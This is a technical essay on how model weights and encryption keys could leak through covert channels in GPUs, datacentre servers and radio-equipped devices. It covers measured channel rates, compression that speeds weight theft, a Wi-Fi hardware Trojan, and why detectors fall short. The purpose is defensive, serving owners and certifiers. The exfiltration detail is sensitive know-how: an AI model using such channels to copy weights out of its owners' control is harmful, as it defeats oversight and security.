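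The other system generates 64-bit encryption keys, each of which stays in use for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, slow enough to ignore under the old advice, would leak a key in less than 11 minutes. The Center suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second instead, so that leaking a key would take longer than the session.

The two limits differ by a factor of five million. The key example is the more convincing of the two. At 10,000 bits per second, the whole image collection would leak in about 24 days, so the Center's tolerance makes sense only if an auditor notices in time and no single image is especially valuable. The Center recognized part of this problem and suggested that trusted software should separately handle any more sensitive information about where the images came from.

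### How long would weights take?

A leading AI model is much larger than the image collection. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model, closing in on U.S. rivals* (2026). Moonshot publishes K3's weights, but the model's size gives a rough idea of how much data a thief would have to extract to steal a closed model.

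The table below divides the sizes of several secrets by four leak rates. It assumes 8 bits per weight and a channel that never stops or makes an error.

| Secret | 0.1 bit/s | 100 bits/s | 5 kilobits/s | 1 megabit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 43 minutes | 2.6 seconds | 0.05 seconds | under 1 millisecond |
| 10 million weights | 25 years | 9 days | 4.4 hours | 80 seconds |
| 70 billion weights | 177,000 years | 177 years | 3.5 years | 6.5 days |
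| 1 trillion weights | 2.5 million years | 2,500 years | 51 years | 93 days |
| 2.8 trillion weights | 7.1 million years | 7,100 years | 142 years | 259 days |

A single channel at the old "high" limit is therefore no threat to a model with a trillion weights. But a model built into a wireless device could plausibly have only ten million weights, which would leak in just over a week at 100 bits per second.

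*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, similarly calculates that 70 billion 8-bit weights would take over three years to leak at 5 kilobits per second. It recommends tolerating leaks of a few kilobits per second because stopping them entirely would cost far more. But the study is about enforcing an international agreement on AI. The datacentre's owner may already have the weights, and inspectors want to stop it from secretly training or running models, both of which require a lot of communication. A weight owner could not safely adopt the same tolerance if the machine also handles keys.

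### Keys leak first

A developer normally encrypts its weights before storing them on someone else's computers. A thief with the encrypted file needs only the key, and a 256-bit key leaks in 43 minutes at 0.1 bits per second. A cloud operator is well placed to steal weights this way, since the encrypted file may already be on its disks.

Replacing the key regularly gives less protection than it would in the Center's example, because a thief who has kept a copy of the encrypted file can still open it with the old key. The key therefore has to stay secret for as long as the weights are worth stealing. An accelerator with encrypted links also has to handle keys, because the weights travel to it under a temporary session key. Anyone who recorded the traffic could decrypt it by obtaining that key later.

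Capacity can also mislead when the secret is this short. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) describes a noiseless channel whose first bit takes one unit of time, the second two, the third four, doubling each time. Its capacity is zero because the average rate falls towards zero as the message gets longer, yet it delivers a 4-bit message without error in 15 units of time. The paper also describes a channel with zero capacity that sends 100 bits at once and then only noise.

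A chip that leaked a key once at startup and then fell silent would behave in much the same way. An evaluator who measured its long-run rate would find nothing. Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. It asks whether a message of n bits can get through in a given time with a given accuracy, and leaves it to the evaluator to decide which combinations are tolerable. (They also objected to the word "bandwidth" for capacity, since in signal theory bandwidth is the range of frequencies a signal occupies.)

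The *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* distinguishes systems that fail once a small, fixed amount of information gets out from systems that fail only if information leaks continuously at a high enough rate. Keys belong to the first kind. Weights are also a fixed amount of information, but they are so large that whether stealing them is practical depends on the sustained rate of the leak. The same accelerator may hold both, and would then need a test for each.

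### What shortens the time

Eight bits per weight is an assumption. Developers often store weights with fewer bits, a technique called quantisation, so that models run faster. Halving the number of bits per weight halves the leak time.

A thief can compress the weights further, because stolen weights don't have to run efficiently straight away. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* tests this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small public model. The method splits each layer's weights into groups and replaces each group with the nearest entry in a short list of typical patterns. It then repeats this on the remaining error, up to four times. After the theft, the thief rebuilds the weights and trains them a little more to repair the damage from compression.

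At 1.15 bits per weight, the repaired model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. The repair used a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, about 0.01% of the amount used to train the original. Random weights given the same training scored no better than guessing, so the repair depended on information in the stolen weights. Compression this strong would cut the time to leak a trillion weights at 1 megabit per second from 93 days to 13.

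Results for a larger model, Qwen2-7B, were weaker. At 1.5 bits per weight, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, though it received only a twentieth as much repair training. The paper's suggestion that thieves might compress some models by a factor of 100 or more relies mainly on Llama-3-70B, whose weights changed little at 0.1 bits each. The researchers did not run that compressed model on a full set of tests, so nobody knows how much ability it kept. If a trillion-weight model still worked at 0.1 bits per weight, it would leak in 28 hours at 1 megabit per second, or 32 years at 100 bits per second.

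An intruder on a server may have the computing power the method requires, but a small hidden circuit may not. The circuit could still round the weights crudely, though this would reduce the quality of the copy somewhat.

Shorter leaks are also less likely to be caught. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* calculates the time in days as

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s),

where M is the model's size in bits and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of the output that can hide data. The paper considers a model of 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights and a thief with up to 200,000 accounts, who can hide data in a tenth of the text they receive. On those figures the theft takes 6,000 days uncompressed and 188 days if compression leaves a thirty-second of the original. If the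 defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing each day, the thief's chance of finishing rises from about 1 in 400 to 83%. The model treats the daily risk as fixed, although a busier thief would probably be easier to spot.

A thief may not need the whole model. Many companies adapt a public model, and only the difference between their version and the public one is secret. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Moonshot permits companies to adapt K3 in this way. LoRA, a common way to adapt a model, trains a small set of extra numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. For the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, the smallest LoRA has about 3 million numbers. At 16 bits each, they would leak in under six days at 100 bits per second.

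The difference can be far smaller still. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) adjusted a public model with about 7.6 billion weights by training 13 numbers, which raised its score on a set of school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%. Those numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which is less than a 256-bit encryption key. A channel of 0.1 bits per second could carry them in about 35 minutes.

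This result is better evidence of what is possible than of what companies have to protect. Morris and colleagues got it with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve problems and receives rewards for correct answers. When they instead trained the 13 numbers on worked examples, the score reached only 83%. They also suggest that the base model may have seen similar problems before, in which case the training would mostly have brought out an existing skill. A thief would need the same base model and the fixed random matrices that turn the 13 numbers into changes to its weights. A company that adapted its model in the ordinary way would not have a 13-number version to steal. Still, the owner of a large model cannot assume that any valuable secret in it is also large.

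A single satellite image is useful on its own, but a thief can't run a random 0.2% of a model's weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* assumes that a partial copy is worth far less than a complete one, which seems right for a model trained from scratch.

### Many devices at once

The times so far are for a single channel. Suppose a developer runs a trillion-weight model on 10,000 chips, and each chip leaks a different part of the model at the old limit of 100 bits per second. Together they leak 1 megabit per second, and the theft takes 93 days instead of 2,500 years.

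The attacker would have to receive all 10,000 signals, which might be difficult if each one travels only a few metres. The chips would also need to send different parts of the model. Serving software partly arranges this by splitting the model across chips, but a fleet that size would run many copies of the model, so several chips would hold the same part. If each chip picked one of 10,000 pieces at random, the attacker would receive many duplicates, and a complete copy would take about ten times as long. That would be about two and a half years, which is still a thousand times faster than one chip alone.

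A foundry that altered a chip's design would put the same sender in every chip it made, so building a leak into a whole fleet would take little more effort than building it into one chip. An evaluator who tests one chip therefore needs to know how many the owner plans to use.

### Setting a limit

The considerations above suggest a simple rule for the highest rate an owner can tolerate from each device:

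R = S / (L × n)

S is the smallest number of bits that would be useful to a thief, L is the number of seconds the secret must be kept, and n is the number of devices that could leak different parts of it. R has to cover all of a device's channels combined.

How long model weights need protecting is partly a commercial judgement. According to Xinhua, the free model K3 ranked third on one independent measure of overall ability when it came out, behind two closed models. If free models stay that close, the commercial advantage of a stolen copy may last only months, though an owner worried about dangerous uses would want to protect the weights for longer.

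For a fleet of 10,000 chips and a lifetime of one year, the limit for a trillion 8-bit weights is 25 bits per second per chip. It falls to 3.6 if the thief can compress the weights to 1.15 bits each, and to 0.3 at 0.1 bits each, which is unproven. The old threshold of 100 bits per second is too high in every case. A threshold of 1 bit per second would be adequate unless the most extreme compression works.

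For a 256-bit key with the same lifetime, the limit is a total of one bit every 34 hours across all the devices that hold the key. An evaluator could hardly measure a rate that low, let alone certify it. The owner would do better to keep long-lived keys out of the accelerator and prevent anyone from recording the encrypted traffic that the accelerator's session keys would unlock.

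## Which paths inside an accelerator and its server would an analysis have to list?

An owner's limit on a device's leak rate applies to the total across all its channels, so an evaluator needs a list of them. The evaluator would naturally start with the memory that holds the weights and work outward, asking of each part of the machine who shares it, whether the maker has documented it, who can change its state, and who can observe the change.

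### From the weights outward

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) divides an AI datacentre into four zones. It is a July draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), numbered SP 800-239. The computing zone contains the accelerators, and the data storage zone contains the datasets and stored models. An access zone connects these to the outside world, and administrators run the machines from a management zone. The draft lists hardware backdoors as a threat but leaves the supply chain, the staff and the buildings to separate work.

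A running model's weights sit in high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips in the same package as the accelerator. The accelerator often has to reload the weights for each token it produces, so a malicious circuit on that route would have repeated access to them without making any unusual request. Programs that use the accelerator one after another also share this memory. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if the system does not clear it properly when a job ends, the next tenant may be able to read what is left, though they give no figures for how often this happens. Uncleared memory would be a very simple storage channel and potentially a very large one, since one handover could pass on everything the memory held.

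The weights pass from this memory through a cache that the whole chip shares and into one of its compute units, each of which has a small, fast memory of its own. NVIDIA's H100 has 132 of these units. Programs running on the same unit compete for the circuits that fetch data, and each can time its own work to tell how busy the other is. NVIDIA documents some of the resulting delays because programmers need to avoid them. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (Han and Talbot, 2026) found others by timing individual memory reads on three generations of chip. One is that each compute unit has four circuits that check whether data is already in its own cache, but together they serve only one read at a time, so one program's reads can hold up another's.

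A large model runs on several accelerators, which exchange partial results. In NVIDIA's systems, links called NVLink connect accelerators in the same rack, and networks such as InfiniBand connect the racks. Any accelerator on a link can add traffic, and the others may detect the delay. The host bus, usually PCIe, connects each accelerator to the server's main processor. It carries the weights when the model starts, then prompts and answers. All the programs on an accelerator share the bus, and several accelerators may share the controller for the server's main memory. PCIe is a public standard, but an analyst would still have to measure how much one tenant's requests delay another's.

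Network cards are the main way out of the server. Encryption hides what a packet contains but not its size or timing, so even a card that cannot read the weights could carry a signal to someone watching the network. Ordinary traffic leaves through gateways, where Guo and Tomlinson note that some high-security datacentres can limit its rate.

The baseboard management controller, a small computer on the server's motherboard, communicates over its own management network, so a rate limit at the ordinary gateways would miss anything it leaked. Administrators use it to restart and repair the machine remotely, whatever state its operating system is in. It can also change startup settings, install firmware, and collect readings of temperature, power draw and fan speed. The threats Guo and Tomlinson list for it include stolen credentials, remote access through insecure interfaces, and attackers using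 it to break into the server.

The accelerator, network card and storage controllers also run firmware, and most of NVIDIA's is closed source. Firmware has high privileges and survives a reinstallation of the operating system, so it could be a capable sender on a covert channel. It could also keep data between jobs, which Lampson's first rule forbids.

Debug and test features exist to expose a chip's internal state. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, identifies memory dumps and performance counters as possible ways around an accelerator's protections. Someone who can touch the machine may also be able to use its debug ports. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on AI systems, includes the use of debug ports in physical access, the most powerful of its four levels of attacker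 access.

Chips also save energy by slowing their clocks or cutting power to idle parts. A program can influence this by varying its workload. Other programs sharing the hardware may detect a delay while a part powers back up, and the operator may see the change in the power readings. Telemetry and metering gather many such signals in one place. Guo and Tomlinson recommend extensive monitoring and logging, partly to catch thieves, but every new log is another output the analyst has to check.

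Manuals would supply only part of this list. The 2024 survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* concludes that vendors' lack of transparency makes systematic evaluation harder, and that attacks on GPUs still depend on reverse engineering.

### A matrix for two tenants

Suppose two tenants, A and B, run programs on the same accelerator at the same time. A's program serves a secret model, B is unrelated to A, and a cloud operator manages the server. The policy allows A's users to receive answers and the operator to receive sensor readings, but neither B nor the operator may learn the weights. A malicious sender could be in A's code, in the firmware or in the chip.

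The matrix below uses Kemmerer's notation: R for reads, M for modifies and brackets for indirect reads. "Load path" is how busy the data-fetching circuits are. "Freed memory" is the data left in memory that a program has released, assuming nothing clears it.

| Operation | Weights | Load path | Host traffic | Power state | Sensor log | Freed memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A runs its model | R | RM | RM | RM | | |
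| A frees memory | R | | | | | M |
| B runs a job | (R) | RM | RM | RM | | |
| B claims memory | (R) | | | | | R |
| Controller records sensors | (R) | (R) | (R) | R | M | |
| Operator requests report | (R) | (R) | (R) | (R) | R | |

Every column except "Weights" contains both an R and an M, which gives five candidate channels:

- Load path: A's side makes the circuits busy or leaves them idle, and B times its own reads.
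- Host traffic: A's side sends data to the server's main memory or pauses, and B notices the delay.
- Power state: A's side changes how hard the chip works. B may notice a change in speed, and the management controller measures the power.
- Sensor log: the controller records those power readings, and the operator requests them.
- Freed memory: A's side leaves data behind, and B reads it.

As with the usage record in the earlier example, the path from the weights to the operator appears only in the indirect reads. All five candidates get Kemmerer's label P, for a potential covert channel. B can also signal to A through the first three, which matters because a hidden sender might wait for an outside signal before it starts sending.

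The matrix can show only the attributes that someone has thought to include. For example, NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) splits one GPU into as many as seven partitions, each with its own compute units, slices of the shared cache, memory controllers and memory channels. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022), a study of attacks between GPUs, described MIG as a secure way to divide a chip. An analyst working from the documented list of separated parts would delete the load path column and might conclude that B could no longer learn anything inside the chip.

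Researchers have since found three shared parts that such an analyst would have missed. The first is a cache of memory addresses that partitions shared on A100-generation chips. NVIDIA says it mitigated this leak in the next generation, according to *Behind Bars* (2026), by Gu, Levine and colleagues. Gu, Levine and colleagues found the second in the way the H100 handles memory barriers, which are instructions that keep memory operations in order. In *PAGE404* (2026), Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh identified the third, a set of counters shared by all the partitions on the GH200, a module that combines a processor with a GPU.

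### Measured rates

The fastest of these channels is the load path. Han and Talbot tested it under NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, which lets separate programs run on the same compute units at once. With one sender and one receiver on every unit of an H100, they transmitted 44 megabits per second through the cache-lookup circuits with fewer than 1% of bits wrong. A second channel, through the memory banks inside each unit, reached 29.3 megabits per second. On older chips, the cache-lookup channel reached 20 megabits per second (V100) and 27 (A100). The rate has risen because newer chips have more compute units and each unit can signal faster.

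MIG prevents this attack by giving each tenant its own compute units, but slower channels remain. In an experiment by Gu, Levine and colleagues, one partition either issued memory barriers or stayed idle while another timed a certain kind of read. The barriers slowed those reads by less than 1%, which was enough to carry up to 1.57 kilobits per second. With two other busy programs on the chip, the rate fell to between 0.77 and 0.93 kilobits per second. The channel also worked on the newer H200. NVIDIA gave the researchers no details of a fix for these chips, but told them its later Blackwell generation has stronger isolation, which weakens the signal.

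On the GH200, hardware counters record how often the GPU reads each region of the server's main memory, so that the system can move frequently used data closer to the GPU. The whole GPU shares 256 counters, and a sender in one partition can take over those that a receiver in another partition is using, which delays the movement of the receiver's data. Nazaraliyev and colleagues sent 8,500 bits per second this way with 1.5% errors, or 15,500 with about 5% errors. A separate channel through the shared driver software reached 8,100 bits per second, but only about half of the attempts succeeded. The counters also keep their values after a program ends if another program is still using the GPU, so a small amount of information can carry over from one job to the next.

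NVIDIA told these researchers that it does not consider the finding a security issue, because the leakage is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. They replied that their attack does not require sharing NVLink. NVIDIA's point about coarseness is somewhat persuasive for the side channels, which revealed only general facts about a neighbour's work, but less so for a covert channel, where the sender decides what each bit means.

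Separate GPUs can also signal to each other. *NVBleed* (2025) reports a channel through NVLink traffic, with an error rate of about 4.8%, on systems with older P100 and V100 chips. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a channel that needs no link between the GPUs. Both GPUs used the same controller for the server's main memory, and a receiver on one could detect when a sender on the other wrote to many different pages. The number of pages mattered more than the amount of data. The signal nearly disappeared when the GPUs used separate controllers.

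The table compares the rates with two secrets, a 256-bit key and 80 gigabytes of weights, which would fill one H100's memory.

| Shared part | Hardware tested | Sender and receiver | Rate | 256-bit key | 80 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache-lookup circuits | H100 | Same compute units | 44 megabits/s | 6 microseconds | 4 hours |
| NVLink | P100 and V100 systems | Separate GPUs | 70.6 kilobits/s | 4 milliseconds | 105 days |
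| Migration counters | GH200 | Separate partitions | 8.5 kilobits/s | 30 milliseconds | 2.4 years |
| Memory barriers | H100 | Separate partitions | 1.57 kilobits/s | 0.2 seconds | 13 years |
| Host memory controller | RTX-series GPUs | Separate GPUs | 20 bits/s | 13 seconds | 1,000 years |

The rates are not strictly comparable because Gu, Levine and colleagues reduced theirs to allow for errors, using the formula from Millen's switch example, while the others are raw rates. A similar reduction would lower the GH200's 8,500 bits per second to about 7,500.

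An experiment establishes only the minimum rate a channel can carry, while a certificate has to state the maximum. The senders in these experiments were all ordinary programs, and a hardware Trojan might be able to change the same shared parts faster than any program could. Even so, every channel in the table except the slowest carries more than 60 times the limit of 25 bits per second per chip worked out earlier for a trillion-weight model on 10,000 chips.

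The owner of a very large model can avoid most of these channels by not sharing the hardware. A trillion weights at 8 bits each would need at least 13 H100s, so such a model has little use for a fraction of a GPU. Gu, Levine and colleagues also expect large services to use MIG less than small ones. With no other tenant on the server, the remaining paths lead to the operator and the network through power readings, telemetry, the management controller and the network cards. These paths matter most for a large model, but none of the experiments measured a rate for them.

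### Leaks of inputs, architecture and weights

Without a sender inside the machine, an attacker has to infer secrets from the side effects of programs that were not designed to leak them. Published attacks of this kind on accelerators have mostly revealed facts about the model's inputs or design.

Gu, Levine and colleagues timed memory barriers to tell which of 20 language models a neighbour was running, and were right about 94% of the time. For one small model, they also determined the exact number of tokens in its answers with 97.4% accuracy, provided that it handled one request at a time. Nazaraliyev and colleagues also identified models from a list of 20 with about 94% accuracy, but this fell to 72% when they trained their classifier on one cloud provider's machine and tested it on another's. Anyone who identifies a public model this way can download its weights. If the model is secret,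 the attacker would learn something about its design but would not obtain its weights.

Song and colleagues estimated the length of a neighbour's answers with a correlation of 0.99. In the best case, they could also tell whether the model had refused a request with 95.5% accuracy, weighting refusals and answers equally. Both attacks require a model that constantly writes to the server's main memory. A production system that transferred data in bursts did not leak enough for them to work, and even under suitable conditions the full attack failed on about a third of new runs.

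Power management can leak inputs too. Intel's AMX, an accelerator built into some server processors, cuts power to parts that are not in use. North Carolina State University's *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data* (2025) reports that timing the resulting delays showed with 81% accuracy whether an item had been in a model's training data. In models that send each request to a few of many specialised subnetworks, the delays always revealed which ones had responded. The researchers describe this as an attack on privacy and explicitly distinguish it from stealing a model. They think a proper fix requires new hardware, because software defences would slow the processor or increase its power use too much.

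The side-channel result of most concern to a weight owner is Han and Talbot's recovery of a full 128-bit encryption key by timing an encryption program on an H100. This took 25 million encryptions with a standard layout of the program's lookup tables and one million with a modified layout. They timed the program directly on the GPU, with no interference, so a real attacker would probably need more encryptions. The attack works on encryption software that uses lookup tables, and is not evidence that the chip's built-in link encryption leaks.

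Weights are much harder to infer than a cryptographic key. A 128-bit key has 16 bytes, and an attacker can test 256 guesses for each one separately, but a large model has billions or trillions of unknown numbers. Researchers have extracted weights from smaller neural networks by measuring power use or electromagnetic emanations. *Kraken* (2026) extends this work to Tensor Cores, the GPU circuits that language models rely on. Tensor Cores run so many calculations in parallel that the signal from any one of them is noisier. *Kraken* also takes a first look at whether language model weights leak at a distance. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) describes extracting weights by power analysis as "harder than you think" in its subtitle. Nobody appears to have published a full recovery of a very large model's weights through a side channel.

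A direct breach is a more immediate danger than a covert channel. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads parts of memory so intensively that bits flip in neighbouring parts. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an attack called GPUBreach used this to corrupt the tables that control access to a GPU's memory. The attacker was then able to read and write any of that memory, and took encryption keys from an NVIDIA software library. Covert channel analysis would not catch this attack because it needs neither a sender nor a slow channel. Anyone certifying an accelerator would have to test its access controls separately.

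### What confidential computing covers

Of the paths listed above, confidential computing protects the server's side of the job and the host bus. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, the GPU releases its session keys only after the signed reports from the processor and the GPU pass verification. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also expect the accelerator to turn off its debugging and measurement features while it processes confidential data.

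Accounts differ on what NVIDIA encrypts. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 encrypts neither its memory nor its NVLink traffic, and that the B100, a Blackwell chip, encrypts both. Jain and colleagues, writing nine months later, say that both generations encrypt the links but not the memory. The later account seems more likely to be right about the memory, because the earlier study could not test a B100, which no cloud provider yet offered in confidential mode. An evaluator would have to check the exact chip and driver. Encrypting the memory would help against someone who attaches a probe to it, but a malicious circuit inside the chip could read the weights after decryption.

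NVIDIA's threat model also excludes denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the memory or connections inside, according to Gu, Valdez and colleagues. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the RAND report on securing weights calls for confidential computing with protection against physical attacks for models with dangerous capabilities. NVIDIA's protections might not meet that standard on their own. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the links between accelerators out of their own design, and they list side channels and malicious components from vendors among the risks that any such system inherits.

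According to NVIDIA's documentation, each MIG partition of a GPU in confidential mode gets its own protected environment, and this design mitigates attacks through the cache. Gu, Levine and colleagues could not test whether their memory-barrier channel would still work in this setup, because NVIDIA had not released the driver for it at the time.

Encryption does little against the channels in the matrix, because the receiver only times its own work and never has to read A's data. Attestation is more useful because it lets the owner confirm that the server is running only code the owner has audited and signed, which makes it much harder for a malicious program to act as the sender. It can also confirm that the firmware is the version NVIDIA released, but not that the firmware or the circuits are harmless.

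## What does a radio in the same device add?

In most of the channels researchers have measured on datacentre accelerators, the receiver is another program on the same machine. A thief has to get that program running and then move its data out of the building. A camera, drone or robot that runs its own AI model can make theft simpler, because it holds the weights and has a radio. The owner allows the device to transmit, and anyone within range can listen without touching it or joining its network.

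In Lampson's terms, the radio signal is a legitimate channel, and a malicious sender can use it to leak data even if the messages are encrypted. Every physical signal has small irregularities that are not part of the message, and a modified transmitter can control them to encode the leaked data. A log of every message the device sent would look normal. A rate limit at a network gateway would not help, because the attacker picks up the signal before it reaches the gateway.

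### A leak inside Wi-Fi

The Wi-Fi Trojan built by Barbaza and colleagues is the clearest test of this idea so far. They assume the attacker knows the model's design, such as the number and type of its layers, but not its weights. The attacker also needs a receiver within Wi-Fi range, which they put at 30 to 50 metres indoors and over 100 metres outdoors. If the accelerator and the radio are on one chip, its designer or manufacturer can add an internal connection between them that a buyer cannot easily inspect.

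The researchers built the victim's transmitter and the attacker's receiver on two programmable radio boards. The modified transmitter leaked one byte of the model in each frame, the short burst Wi-Fi uses to send data. A full-size frame and its acknowledgement take about 322 microseconds at 54 megabits per second, so the channel leaks about 3,105 bytes (25 kilobits) per second. At that rate, sending one copy of the smallest model, a 61-kilobyte network that reads handwritten digits, takes 20 seconds. The largest, a 22-megabyte image classifier called MobileNetV3-Large, takes 1 hour 58 minutes.

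When the changes to the signal were small, the ordinary receiver made no more errors than with an unmodified transmitter. Larger changes made the leak easier to read but harmed normal reception. The Trojan added about 1% to the transmitter's digital logic and had no noticeable effect on power use. It would take up a smaller share of a complete chip, but it would also need a connection to the accelerator's memory.

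With a strong signal, the attacker's receiver got fewer than one bit in 100 million wrong, or at most one or two errors in the largest model. At the weakest signal that still supports fast, reliable Wi-Fi, it got about 7 bits in 10,000 wrong, or more than 120,000 in the same model. With these errors, every model except the smallest lost much of its accuracy. Combining nine copies to remove the errors was enough to restore all the models. This would take about 18 hours for the largest model.

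These results are good evidence that a transmitter can carry a hidden message of this kind, but weaker evidence about a complete theft. The prototype had no accelerator. The researchers also calculated the rate from the timing of Wi-Fi frames, then used that rate to calculate the leak times. They tested one of the stolen models, an object detector, on only eight images.

The calculated rate assumes that the device transmits large frames without pausing. Smaller frames take less time, so the device can send more of them. The same timings imply a ceiling of about 10,000 bytes per second for nearly empty frames. A certifier would have to record this maximum, which is more than three times the published rate.

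### From small models to large ones

Most devices transmit only some of the time, and the leak pauses when they stop. The table compares a device that transmits constantly, at the published rate, with one that sends ten frames a second. It assumes a strong signal and a single copy.

| Secret | Size | Constant transmission | Ten frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 32 bytes | 0.01 seconds | 3 seconds |
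| Smallest LoRA for an 8-billion-weight model | 6 megabytes | 32 minutes | 7 days |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 22 megabytes | 1 hour 58 minutes | 25 days |
| 3 billion weights at 4 bits | 1.5 gigabytes | 5.6 days | 4.8 years |
| 70 billion weights at 8 bits | 70 gigabytes | 260 days | 220 years |
| 1 trillion weights at 8 bits | 1 terabyte | 10 years | 3,200 years |

Leaking a model with 70 billion weights would therefore take about 260 days of uninterrupted transmission, and few battery-powered devices could hold such a model. The threat is more serious for models small enough to run on a phone or a robot. Under the earlier rule for setting limits, an owner who wants to protect a 22-megabyte model on one device for a year can tolerate a leak of about 5.6 bits per second. The Wi-Fi channel is about 4,500 times faster.

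Errors in the copied weights could also limit the theft of a larger model. In the experiments by Barbaza and colleagues, bigger models generally tolerated fewer errors. MobileNetV3-Large began to lose accuracy with fewer than one wrong bit in 10 million, while the 8-bit digit reader tolerated about one in 1,000. But the digit reader also tolerated more errors at 8 bits per weight than at 32, because one wrong bit can make a 32-bit number enormously larger or smaller. The researchers did not test a language model, so it is hard to say whether model size or the number of bits per weight would matter more there.

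An attacker who wants a model from a product on public sale can buy the product and take it apart. A radio leak is more useful when the attacker can get near a device but cannot obtain it, for example in a factory, or when the owner loads the secret model after buying the hardware.

### Why ordinary radio tests miss it

Compliance tests check whether a radio meets the standard for its type. Engineers measure the signal's strength relative to noise, the share of bits that arrive wrong, how far the signal deviates from its ideal form, and how much power spills into neighbouring frequencies. Each measurement has a tolerance because no transmitter is perfect, so a radio that leaks data can still pass if the leak keeps every measurement within its tolerance.

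Normal reception also hides the leak. Walls and reflections distort every radio signal, so a receiver estimates the distortion and corrects it, which also removes deliberate changes. According to Barbaza and colleagues, earlier experiments showed that their type of channel got past every conventional radio test then known. Finding the altered circuit is a separate problem, and it is hard for a buyer who has neither the design files nor a clean chip for comparison.

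Ordinary measurements do catch some other leaks. *AI-Enabled Covert Channel Detection in RF Receiver Architectures* (Abdelazim, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve kinds of hidden radio sender. An engineer could expose several of them by analysing the signal's spectrum or its deviation from the ideal form. But each test works against only some of the twelve, and the paper lists no studied defence for two of them. A laboratory would have to run many tests and still couldn't cover every kind.

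### Training a detector

Abdelazim and colleagues instead trained a small neural network to classify each frame as clean or leaking, using the raw signal at the receiver. Their data covered four of the twelve kinds, including the one in the Wi-Fi attack. They put the detector in the receiver because whoever planted a Trojan in the transmitter could also disable a detector there.

The detector's accuracy depended on the signal-to-noise ratio, measured in decibels (dB). At 20 dB the signal is 100 times as powerful as the noise, and at 1 dB it is only slightly stronger. Averaged over levels from 1 to 29 dB, the detector was right about 90% of the time. Above 20 dB, where Wi-Fi works reliably, it was right more than 97% of the time.

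The researchers argue that the detector's mistakes at low signal quality matter less, because the attacker cannot read the leak properly either. For the kind of leak in the Wi-Fi attack, error-free reading without any correction takes at least 24 dB, while the detector passes 90% accuracy at 11 dB. This margin is useful, but it shrinks if the attacker collects repeated copies, which lowers the requirement to 20 dB, or has a better antenna than the receiver doing the checking.

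The test data is a bigger limitation. All of it came from one board, with a cable connecting its transmitter to its own receiver. The leaked message was always the same 11 bytes, repeated continuously, so the network may have partly learned to recognise that message or the quirks of that board. The researchers also had to speed up one of the four senders to compare it with the others. Its original version leaked at most 5 bits per second, which is too slow to leak most models but fast enough to leak a 256-bit key in under a minute. The results do not show whether the detector would catch it at that speed.

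Researchers from the same laboratory disagree about whether the method can detect unfamiliar kinds of leak. Abdelazim and colleagues write that it can handle even undocumented variants, whereas Barbaza and colleagues warn that detection becomes unreliable if the attacker uses a technique missing from the training data. The warning is more convincing. A fair test would train the network on three kinds of sender and try it on the fourth, but in the published results the network was always trained on all four. The closest test used a simpler detector that learned only from clean frames and flagged anything unusual. It averaged 66% accuracy and never exceeded 75%.

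The Trojan in the Wi-Fi experiment was always active, but its designers note that an attacker could make it wait for a particular input. A detector that runs permanently in the receiver might catch such a leak when it started.

### Why the false-alarm rate matters

The 97% accuracy figure combines missed leaks and false alarms. The data had four leaking frames for every clean one, so if the test kept that ratio, a detector that called every frame a leak would have scored 80%. In real use nearly all transmitters are presumably clean, so false alarms would matter far more than they do in the 97% figure.

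The published figures for clean frames are less encouraging than the overall accuracy. At 13 dB, the detector mistook about a quarter of them for one of the four kinds of leak. Above 20 dB, it classified at least 92% of each group correctly, so up to 8% of clean frames could still raise false alarms. Abdelazim and colleagues consider a false alarm less serious than a missed leak, which is reasonable for a single frame. But they propose that the receiver stop communicating as soon as it detects a covert channel. On a busy link with 3,105 frames a second, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 31 alarms every second.

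A certifier could avoid this by judging a device on many frames. If 8% of clean frames and more than 90% of leaking frames trigger the detector, a few hundred frames should be enough to tell a clean device from a leaking one. This works only if the detector's errors are independent from frame to frame. A harmless flaw in one transmitter might trigger the detector on nearly every frame, and collecting more frames would then make the certifier more confident in the wrong result.

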